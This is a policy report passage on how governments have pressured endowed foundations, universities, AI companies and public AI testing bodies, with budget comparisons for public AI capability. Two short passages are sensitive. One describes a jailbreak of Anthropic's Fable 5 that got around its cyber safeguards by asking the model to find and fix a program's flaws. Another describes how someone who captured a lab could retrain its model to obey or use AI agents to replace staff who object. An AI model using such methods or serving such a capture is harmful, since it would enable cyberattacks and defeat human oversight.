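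Sweden set up eleven foundations, most of them in the first half of 1994. The largest, the Foundation for Strategic Research (SSF), received 6 billion kronor for science, engineering and medicine, and Mistra received 2.5 billion for environmental research. Ministers chose the first boards. After that, most boards would choose all but one of their own members, and the government would appoint the other. *Ändring i stiftelselagen* (1996), an opinion from the Swedish parliament's constitutional committee (Konstitutionsutskottet), confirms that the charters were meant to leave parliament and government with no further control over the capital.

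The Social Democrats returned to power that autumn, during a budget crisis. They asked seven of the foundations to apply for new rules on choosing their boards, and the education minister, Carl Tham, wanted them to pay for some research that the state had been funding. According to the medical journal Läkartidningen (1996), none of the seven would apply. They also refused to take over the state's spending, because their charters did not allow it. A good mandate should give an institution the same written grounds for refusing.

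The government then cut its own research budget in fields close to those the foundations funded. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, describes the cuts as an attempt to force the foundations to fill the gap. The Medical Research Council, which lost 52 million kronor for 1997, halved the number of new junior posts and reduced every project grant by 17%. An endowment can't prevent such cuts. If ministers withdraw a krona for every krona a foundation spends, the foundation stays independent but its field gets no extra money overall.

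### How the government regained the boards

The government also changed the law. A new Foundation Act let only a foundation's own board apply to change its charter, and a separate state agency had to approve the change. These rules were due to apply to state-created foundations from 1 January 1997. The government proposed an extra clause, starting the same day, that let ministers rewrite the charter of any state-created foundation without asking its board, so these foundations never had the new protection without that exception.

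The first draft would have let ministers change even a foundation's purpose. The Council on Legislation, a panel of judges that reviews bills, thought that version was probably constitutional but called the matter doubtful, and the government removed the purpose from the clause. The clause still covered the choice of board members, the investments and the audit.

The constitutional committee approved the bill by ten votes to seven. The majority reasoned that the foundations would keep their property, so the state was not taking it. It also mattered to them that the state had created these foundations itself. The government had conceded that the same law might well be unconstitutional if it applied to foundations with private founders. The dissenters answered that whoever controls a foundation's board and investments can in practice change its purpose too.

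The Swedish parliament debated the bill on 28 November (Riksdagen 1996). Stig Rindborg, a conservative, argued that parliament had already exercised its democratic influence over the money by giving it away. He said that by the government's logic, ministers could also tell civil servants how to spend their salaries. Eva Arvidsson, for the Social Democrats, called it "a question of democracy". She argued that her party's opponents had locked up public money, and that no later parliament could influence how the foundations spent it, however long they lasted. Roy Ottosson of the Greens thought the original transfer had been an ugly trick, but he also opposed the new law. The Centre Party offered a compromise in which ministers would appoint up to a third of each board, but Arvidsson insisted on a majority.

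Parliament passed the bill, and ministers took over all appointments at the research foundations. They chose Ingvar Carlsson, the Social Democratic prime minister until that March, to chair SSF. Läkartidningen reported that seven of SSF's thirteen seats would go to people from the state research councils, and that every board would include one or two members of parliament. Tham said none of this would make the work politically directed. But *Shaping Strategic Research* (Benner and Sörlin 2007), which drew on more than fifty interviews, found that the state used its new right to intervene in decisions at both Mistra and SSF. Relations improved after the 1998 election, when the economy had recovered and the government no longer needed the money so badly.

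A later centre-right government gave most of the appointments back. The bill proposing this, Regeringen's *Ökad frihet för vissa stiftelser som finansierar forskning* (2010), argued that the 1997 takeover had defeated the purpose of having funders independent of the state. Ministers now appoint two of SSF's ten board members. But the bill left the 1997 clause in place, and the government promised only some restraint in using it.

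The endowment protected the capital. SSF's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, shows that the foundation has paid out 18.6 billion kronor since 1994 and still manages 12.4 billion, about twice what it started with. The written purposes also survived, but the boards lost their independence in less than three years and took more than a decade to regain it. Both sides in the constitutional committee agreed that any foundation the state creates after 1997 has weaker rights from the start, because it is created under the new clause. If a Swedish government endowed an AI institute today, the next government could replace the institute's board. Private co-founders might make that harder, although the committee did not have to decide such a case.

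### Harvard

Harvard University is richer than Wellcome and HHMI, with an endowment of $56.9 billion in June 2025. But the endowment pays for less than 40% of Harvard's budget, and donors have restricted about four-fifths of the capital to particular uses, such as scholarships or professorships. Harvard also relies on tuition, gifts, foreign students and, in a normal year, almost $700 million in federal research money.

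In April 2025 the Trump administration demanded changes to Harvard's governance, hiring and admissions. It accused the university of failing to protect Jewish students from harassment, a problem that Harvard's own task force documented. Harvard refused the demands on 14 April, and the government froze $2.2 billion in multi-year grants the same day. In May the Department of Homeland Security withdrew Harvard's permission to enrol foreign students, who made up more than a quarter of the student body. In June Trump issued a proclamation that barred new foreign students from entering the country to study at Harvard. He also called for Harvard to lose its tax exemption.

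A federal judge blocked both visa measures within days. In September she ruled that the grant freeze was unlawful, in part because it punished Harvard for protected speech. The government appealed in December. In February 2026 Trump demanded $1 billion in damages, the Defense Department said it would end military officers' courses at Harvard, and the Justice Department sued for admissions records.

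Harvard's wealth let it wait for the courts. It put $250 million of its own money into research that had lost grants, and it could borrow cheaply. Columbia University, whose endowment is about a quarter the size, settled with the administration in July 2025 for $221 million. The comparison is loose, since Columbia also depended more on federal research money. Harvard could not have held out indefinitely, because replacing $700 million a year of federal research money at a 4% payout would take another $17.5 billion of unrestricted capital.

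A tax has been harder to resist than the president's measures, because judges could stop those for breaking existing law, while Congress can write a new tax into the law. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax on the investment income of the richest universities from 1.4% to as much as 8%, depending on endowment per student. Harvard expected to pay about $300 million a year, which is what $7.5 billion of capital yields at 4%. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown to face increased 4% endowment tax next fiscal year* (2025) reports that Brown, a much less wealthy university, will see its rate rise from 1.4% to 4% because its endowment has grown past $750,000 per student.

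An institution that takes no federal money has less to lose, but the government can still put pressure on it. In January 2025 an executive order directed agencies to identify possible investigations of diversity programmes, including at foundations with assets of $500 million or more. The next month HHMI ended a $60 million programme to make university science teaching more inclusive. The timing suggests that HHMI acted out of caution, but doesn't prove it. In the same year the House of Representatives voted to tax the investment income of the largest private foundations at up to 10%, and only the Senate's objection kept the measure out of the final law.

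An AI institute would probably be vulnerable in the same ways. Many AI researchers need visas, and the institute would want government data and tax exemption. It could reduce the risk by refusing government grants and holding enough cash, free of donor restrictions, to cover a few years' spending.

### Who checks an endowed body?

Arvidsson's objection is serious, because an endowment weakens good oversight as well as bad. Trustees who choose their own successors can drift from the institution's purpose, or do very little, and the institution still keeps its income. Parliament created Nesta to support talent and innovation in science, technology and the arts. Since 2021 Nesta has concentrated on early childhood, obesity and home heating. No voter or minister chose this new focus, though it may be a better one.

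It can be hard to tell drift from independence, though. Of the three foundations Benner and Sörlin studied, only Mistra really tried to carry out the founders' plan. It rejected almost all 140 applications in its first round because they failed to combine disciplines, and it kept to the plan despite criticism from some academics. SSF took its staff from the research councils and universities, listened to researchers who wanted the money spread evenly, and ended up funding much that looked like ordinary academic research. Nobody in government had ordered this; the people who received the grants had pulled the foundation towards the kind of work they were used to.

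The 2010 reform may have strengthened that pull, because universities and research agencies now nominate many of SSF's board members. For an AI testing body, the equivalent would be to let AI companies nominate the board. The National Audit Office objected to the reform because it thought the state already knew too little about how the foundations managed their money and would now know less. SSF asked the government to keep appointing its chair, which suggests that a foundation can find some connection to ministers useful.

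The government responded to the auditors with openness. The foundations follow the same public-records rules as state agencies, and SSF's charter gives two national academies the right to examine its work. These checks let outsiders criticise a foundation but not direct it, which seems about right for an AI body too. They are weaker when reviewers share a profession with the people they review.

A founder can also limit the life of the fund. SSF's charter allows it to spend its capital, so it may have to persuade someone that it deserves more. *The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research* (2014), an impact study that SSF commissioned, argues that the state must eventually take the task back because the money is finite. More recently, SSF has asked the government for new capital. Having to ask gives the public a chance to reconsider, but it also gives ministers back some of the influence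 the endowment was meant to remove.

The investments can create a conflict of interest as well. AI developers and chipmakers now make up a large part of the stock market, so a testing body whose endowment was invested across the whole market would lose money if its own report sent their shares down. The body could exclude those companies and accept a less diversified portfolio, or let an outside manager invest the money without telling the testers what the fund holds.

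## What AI capability can a public body hold, and on whom would it depend?

The endowment calculations started from budgets of $100 million, $1 billion and $20 billion a year. How much AI that money buys depends on what the institution wants to hold. The cheapest option is privileged access to models that companies own. Public compute, which a government buys and lends to researchers, costs more. With enough compute, an institution can train an open model, which anyone may download, though it would be some way behind the best models. The most expensive option is a frontier model of its own. At every level, the institution depends on outsiders who can cut off something it needs.

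### Access to companies' models

AISI works this way, with funding of about £66 million a year in 2025. Several developers let it test their models before release, so the models it can access are at the public frontier or slightly ahead of it. This level gives a public body more capability for its money than any other.

AISI can't guarantee that it will keep its access, though. A developer that disliked its findings could shorten the next test or decline to take part. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), which argues for publicly run AI, describes similar problems for outside auditors in general. The developer may watch what they do, can revoke their access, and often gives them no way to check whether the model they are testing is the one it sells. A legal duty to give access would make refusal harder, but testers might still have to rely on the developer to tell them which model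 they were testing.

### Public compute

Britain's national programme, the AI Research Resource, gives academics and start-ups access to supercomputers. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI's chips are roughly as powerful as H100s, so OpenAI had about 300 times as much compute. In June 2025 the British government promised £1 billion to expand the national resource twentyfold by 2030. It would then have roughly a fifteenth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

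Public compute usually depends on Nvidia and on the American government, which controls exports of advanced chips. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), calls Switzerland fortunate to have bought its chips before Washington restricted them. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have capped sales to Switzerland but not to Britain or Germany. It withdrew the rule in May, days before companies had to comply, and Switzerland had no vote on either decision.

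The same rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Under such a rule, a public laboratory in the United States might need its government's permission to share a model with a foreign partner.

An institution that owns its chips can at least keep using them until they wear out or become obsolete, often after about five years. One that rents from a cloud company avoids the cost and delay of building, but the company can decline to renew the contract or, in a shortage, serve its larger customers first.

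### An open model behind the frontier

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the most ambitious public models so far. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, training data and code. According to its first technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the main training run took about 6 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour is one GPU-hour). Denain and Wu assume that a comparable chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). At those prices, renting the same time would have cost about $9 million to $18 million.

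The project did not pay that in cash. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs Apertus and other research, has CHF 20 million of government money until 2028 (Ibrahim 2025, *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland*). EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* puts the initiative's allocation on Alps, the national supercomputer, at more than 20 million GPU-hours a year. At the same rental prices, those hours are worth $30 million to $60 million a year, far more than the grant. The people who allocate time on Alps may therefore have more power over Apertus than the officials who approve its money. Apertus's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges that the allocation is contested.

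People close to Apertus give different impressions of how far behind it is. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus for its clients, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Martin Jaggi, who co-leads Apertus, sounded more optimistic in an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m. He said that open-weight models, whose developers release the weights but not the training data, were a few months behind the frontier, and that fully open models were a few months behind those.

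Jaggi was describing open models as a class, and Magnolfi's estimate is probably closer for Apertus itself. The larger version of Apertus took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, around a third of the usual estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the version released in July 2026 beats its predecessor on nearly every benchmark. Frontier models have improved too, so an estimate of two years may still be about right in late 2026, or slightly too low. Jaggi expected a completely new model towards the end of the year, but it is now due in 2027, according to the official roadmap.

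A model also needs computers to run on after training. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports that the nonprofit used 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries to offer Apertus to the world when the model came out. That is equivalent to 13 chips running for a year.

*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI projects on a six-level scale from mostly private to fully public. It puts Spain's Alia at the top, as a "fully autonomous" public system with its own data, models and computers. But Alia's developers trained it on a Barcelona supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips, so even a project at the top of the scale has an American supplier.

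An institution can save most of the training cost by adapting a company's open-weight model. The company can't take back downloaded copies, but it can withhold the next version. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Llama 4 will be the last open Llama release as Meta turns to closed models.

A ministry or an army would gain nothing exclusive by taking over the Apertus team, because the model is openly released and they can already download it. For the same reason, the team could not keep the model from an army it disapproved of.

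### A frontier model of one's own

No public body is known to have trained a frontier model, so the only actual budgets come from companies. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Both companies spend part of these sums on serving customers.

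A single training run costs much less, and its price is a misleading guide to the total bill. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. But Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only about a tenth of it went on the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. A government that budgeted only for the final run would have no money for the research needed to work out how to train the model.

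The owner of a data centre must pay for the buildings and chips up front. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion as the typical cost of building a one-gigawatt data centre, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate it. If the owner replaced everything every five years, the yearly cost would be about $8.5 billion, though the buildings should last longer than that.

Private investors will finance frontier AI at a loss for a while. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. A minister would have to defend such losses to parliament every year, without the prospect of an eventual share sale.

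Even a public frontier laboratory would depend on the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and a public laboratory would probably have to do the same at first. Its suppliers could include Google, which develops frontier models itself, and Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

### What each budget would buy

Suppose an institution spends half its budget on compute and pays $2 per GPU-hour, which is within Denain and Wu's range.

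| Yearly budget | Compute | Level it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 25 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the Swiss AI Initiative gets | Privileged access with a strong testing staff, or an open model like Apertus, but probably not both |
| $1 billion | 250 million GPU-hours, about 40 times the main Apertus run | An open model perhaps several months to a year behind the frontier |
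| $20 billion | 5 billion GPU-hours, or about 570,000 chips running all year | A serious attempt at a frontier model |

The middle row is based on two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute in a recent year and have released open-weight models. A public laboratory with $500 million for compute would have more than the two combined. It might get less for its money, though, because Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on over 13 million exchanges collected from Claude, a method that AI companies' terms of use restrict and that a public body should not copy.

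The last row is the least certain. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so it passed a rate of $10 billion a year only about twelve months before the latest figures. A public laboratory with few customers could devote a larger share of its compute to research, but it would start without the companies' experience. It might reach the frontier once and then fall behind unless its budget kept growing.

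### Staff

Most of the other half of the budget goes on people, and companies can outbid a public body for them. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. At that rate, $100 million would pay fewer than 70 people and leave nothing for computers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earns roughly $14 million in revenue per employee, so it has a strong reason to pay good researchers what they ask.

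Researchers want more than money. AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and it can offer researchers early access to several companies' models, which no single company can. But a public body will probably lose many people after a few years. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich, a short journey from the people who build Apertus. Limits on the jobs staff may take next would reduce the conflict of interest but also make the public job less attractive.

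### Should states build AI at all?

Advocates of public AI mostly want a counterweight to AI companies. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues for a public option, like the postal service, that sets a minimum standard of price, quality and ethics for private firms to beat. The Public AI Network (2024) expects companies to raise prices and cut corners once customers depend on them, and it wants public models with permanent funding so that others can safely build on them. Sieker and colleagues want governments to ensure that at least one fully open model always comes close to the best proprietary ones.

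The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) argues that Britain cannot afford to compete at the frontier and doesn't need to. It proposes a national open-source laboratory that would adapt open models for hospitals and government departments, prepare British data and maintain shared software. The institute is probably right about the cost. A budget of $20 billion (about £15 billion) is well above the roughly £9 billion a year that Britain's main research funder spends on all fields combined.

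But the laboratory would not be independent. It would grow out of a government AI team, and the institute wants it to report to a minister or to an official in the prime minister's office. It would also rely on whatever open models American and Chinese companies chose to release.

Much of this disagreement is about what the model would be used for. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents, including for its migration office, and a model two years behind the frontier can do that well. The defensive laboratories that Bengio proposes would need a model much closer to the best available. The case for a publicly owned frontier model depends on needs like theirs, since cheaper models can already do most routine government work.

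Other critics doubt that public bodies can do this well at any scale. According to SwissCommunity, the Swiss journalist François Pilet said Apertus had cost CHF 10 million and compared this to paying for "a modern art performance". Anthropic spends about that much on compute every three hours. Tan and colleagues raise the general objection that bureaucracies move slowly, fail to attract talent and are vulnerable to capture. They reply that public money built GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, and that governments already spend heavily on AI and could get more public benefit from that spending. They also suggest funding nonprofits, and they name CERN and the web's standards body, W3C, as institutions that resist capture.

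The reply makes a stronger case that public institutions can be competent than that they can resist capture. GPS and the forerunner of the internet were Pentagon projects, so they are poor evidence that a public institution can stay independent of the military. Hubble was eventually a great success, but it reached orbit years late with a flawed mirror. In 2017 the W3C adopted a standard for copy protection in web video that Google, Microsoft and Netflix had helped write, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned in protest. CERN is a stronger example, though it has never held anything that a military urgently wanted.

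### How frontier AI differs from money and news

AI institutions have no agreed measure of success comparable to the inflation rate for a central bank. Apertus has had more than four million downloads, while Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments. It does well at translation and badly at programming for its size. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, cares most about whether the sources support every part of an answer, and had not used Apertus for clients by September 2026. A director could cite some of these facts to defend the project, and a minister could cite others to justify replacing the director. A founding law could reduce this problem by naming the measures in advance and letting an outside panel revise them.

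Revision would have to be frequent, because the technology changes within months. A BBC charter lasts about ten years and a Fed governor's full term fourteen, while Anthropic's yearly compute bill grew about ninetyfold in roughly three years. The BBC lost income slowly when ministers froze its licence fee for six years, but a frontier laboratory could be obsolete long before such a freeze ended. A government could therefore neutralise the laboratory by freezing its budget, without dismissing anybody or changing its mandate. An endowment would not solve this if costs kept rising faster than its returns.

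AI can also do the work of employees who might object. Several older institutions had such employees, including journalists with shared professional norms and Roy Woodruff at Livermore. Someone who captures a newsroom still needs people to write the news. But if a laboratory has its own capable model, whoever captures it could give much of the work to the model and let the objectors leave. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a similar argument about soldiers and officials in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

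There would soon be enough computers for this. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once as agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It is less certain how far those agents could replace a particular institution's staff, and people would still have to run the data centre.

A model may refuse improper orders too. The Apertus team publishes a charter of the values it trains into the model, so outsiders can check what the model is supposed to do. But whoever has the weights can retrain the model to obey. An institution that only has access through a company can't retrain the model this way, and the company's limits on use still apply to anyone who takes over the institution. A body that holds its own weights would need a substitute for that outside check. For example, it could require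 several people with protected jobs to approve any retraining, and let them read the records of the instructions given to the model.

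## How have governments pressed AI companies and testing bodies?

A company's limits on the use of its model can restrain someone who captures a public institution only if the company can defend those limits. In early 2026 the US Defense Department tried to make Anthropic give up two of them. Over the rest of the year, other parts of the US government pressed Anthropic again, as well as Britain's AISI and the US government's own testing centre. Their methods became less formal over time, which made the officials' reasons harder to check.

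### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

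That autumn the department asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data.

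On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, since the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that the government can't do without it.

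Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies complied within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which pays for the weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

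The department relied on two procurement laws, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). One, section 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security computer systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and notify Congress. The other law, from 2018, covers supply chain security. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

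### Two courts disagree

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The department's whole written case was a four-page memo dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. In it, the department warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. By August, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once it was running on the department's systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model.

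The memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had emailed Anthropic about the contract the day after Hegseth signed the designation, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The government had a serious argument. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, and no commander would want to depend on that call. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump, complains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates in military operations.

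The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more receptive to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. It weighed Anthropic's "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against interfering in military procurement during an armed conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and covered by the contract (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

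The two courts applied different laws, and they may also have considered different risks. Anthropic can't change a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it could train the next version to refuse. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear this, while Lin found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive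 in three major cases since 2018.

The department used its power as a customer, and Hegseth tried to extend its boycott to Anthropic's other customers. Lin ruled that section 3252 did not authorise the wider boycott. But a public AI body that sold services to a defence ministry could face similar treatment, and few could afford to fight in two courts at once.

The dispute also showed a weakness in relying on a company's limits. When a public body uses a model through the company's own servers, the company can monitor the use and cut it off. But Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's instructions to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy, so its two limits existed only in the contract.

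Anthropic won in California partly on free speech grounds. The US Constitution protects the speech of private companies and nonprofits, but it gives a federal agency no comparable right against its own government. An American AI body set up as a private nonprofit could therefore bring a free speech claim over retaliation, which a government testing centre could not.

### The June export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, in early June. Three days later, on the evening of Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

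This time the government used export controls. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an order can apply to people who never leave the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

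The government did not publish its security case, so most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards meant to stop people using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. The model has to find flaws before it can fix them, and an attacker could exploit the ones it finds. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

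Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But it admitted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for now, and that someone would probably find a much broader method eventually. Officials therefore had some reason to worry even if this method was harmless.

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, accepts that a government should care about the release of tools that make cyberattacks easier. He objects mostly to the procedure, because the government acted alone, without published standards, and apparently against one company when its competitors' models may have been similar. A large group of cybersecurity experts protested within days that the order had hurt defenders without a compelling reason. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a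 transparent process set out in law.

The order lasted eighteen days. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The short suspension, which ended after a review, is at least as consistent with a real security scare as with retaliation. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, which is a reason to suspect retaliation, but the public evidence includes nothing like the angry posts and friendly emails that persuaded Lin. Other officials had also been working with Anthropic since April on using an earlier Mythos model for cyber defence.

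Whatever its motive, an order like this would be a serious problem for an international AI body. It covered foreigners everywhere, so by its terms AISI's British testers also lost access, even though AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A laboratory in Geneva that relied on an American model could lose it in one evening, and a laboratory in the United States might have to lock out its foreign staff even if it owned its model's weights.

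By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had known since June how quickly the Commerce Department could stop a release, which may be why officials could get so much by asking.

### The request about AISI

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). No one has identified anything that made the request legally binding.

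A senior official said the reason was that "they're American companies". The US government wanted to make sure their systems were secure before allies received them, and the official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and had worked on Fable 5 in the spring. American agencies may have tested both models first, so the official's statement could still be accurate.

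Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model. The company said that only American organisations would have it at first, and that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap but said the institute still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" (Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). It isn't clear whether Anthropic would have shared the model if nobody had asked it not to.

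The White House dropped the request within about three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters summary of a *Telegraph* story, presents the reversal as a sign that the US is softening its position on international safety work.

Evidence of an improper motive is thin here too. A government that believes a new model can break into computers has a good reason to check its own systems before telling anyone else. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, mentions a remark by Trump that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The remark suggests hostility to foreign testers, but it does not show that anyone wanted to protect a company from a critical report.

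### Why AISI had so little protection

AISI had no right to see Mythos 5.1. The British government created the institute in 2023 inside the ministry responsible for science and technology, and companies choose whether to let it test their models. No statute gives it powers or sets out its purpose, so ministers can change that purpose without asking Parliament. They did so in February 2025, when they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and focused it more on security threats.

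The arrangement has worked better than it sounds. Companies may share more with testers who can't punish them, and Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. But Koopman reports that several of its staff have been signed off work with stress.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give AISI more independence by turning it into an arm's-length body. Two years later Britain still has no such law. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI's position as delicate amid growing calls for regulation.

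A statute could protect AISI's purpose from a British minister, but it would offer less protection against pressure from the US government. Suppose Parliament barred companies from releasing a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it. A company that agreed to a White House request to keep its model from AISI would then have to postpone its British launch and lose sales. That would give it a commercial reason, which it lacks today, to resist an informal request. But it would still have to obey an American export order, and British customers would then have to wait for the model.

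### CAISSI and the White House

The American counterpart of AISI is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a centre that was already weak.

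CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the parent institute has also been the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safe AI systems are, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

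The White House needed no legal power to make its request. The Associated Press calls CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the commerce secretary oversees the centre, and the president can dismiss the secretary at will. A centre with no permanent director and a tiny budget would also have more reason to seek the White House's goodwill than the agencies Barkow described.

Critics fear that the White House could soften CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That hope is reasonable, because the centre badly needs both, and even an independent testing centre is not much use if nobody important listens to it. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

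There is no public evidence that the White House has changed or suppressed a finding. The centre had stopped publishing by August, and the request appears to have come later, so the new reporting line probably did not cause the stop. Poor funding, the lack of a director or an instruction from elsewhere in the government could explain it. But without published reports, outsiders could not tell if someone altered the centre's conclusions. Informal reporting makes changes even harder to detect because it may leave few records.

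CAISSI's weakness matters more because the administration relies heavily on the companies. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not explained how it will check whether they are doing it.

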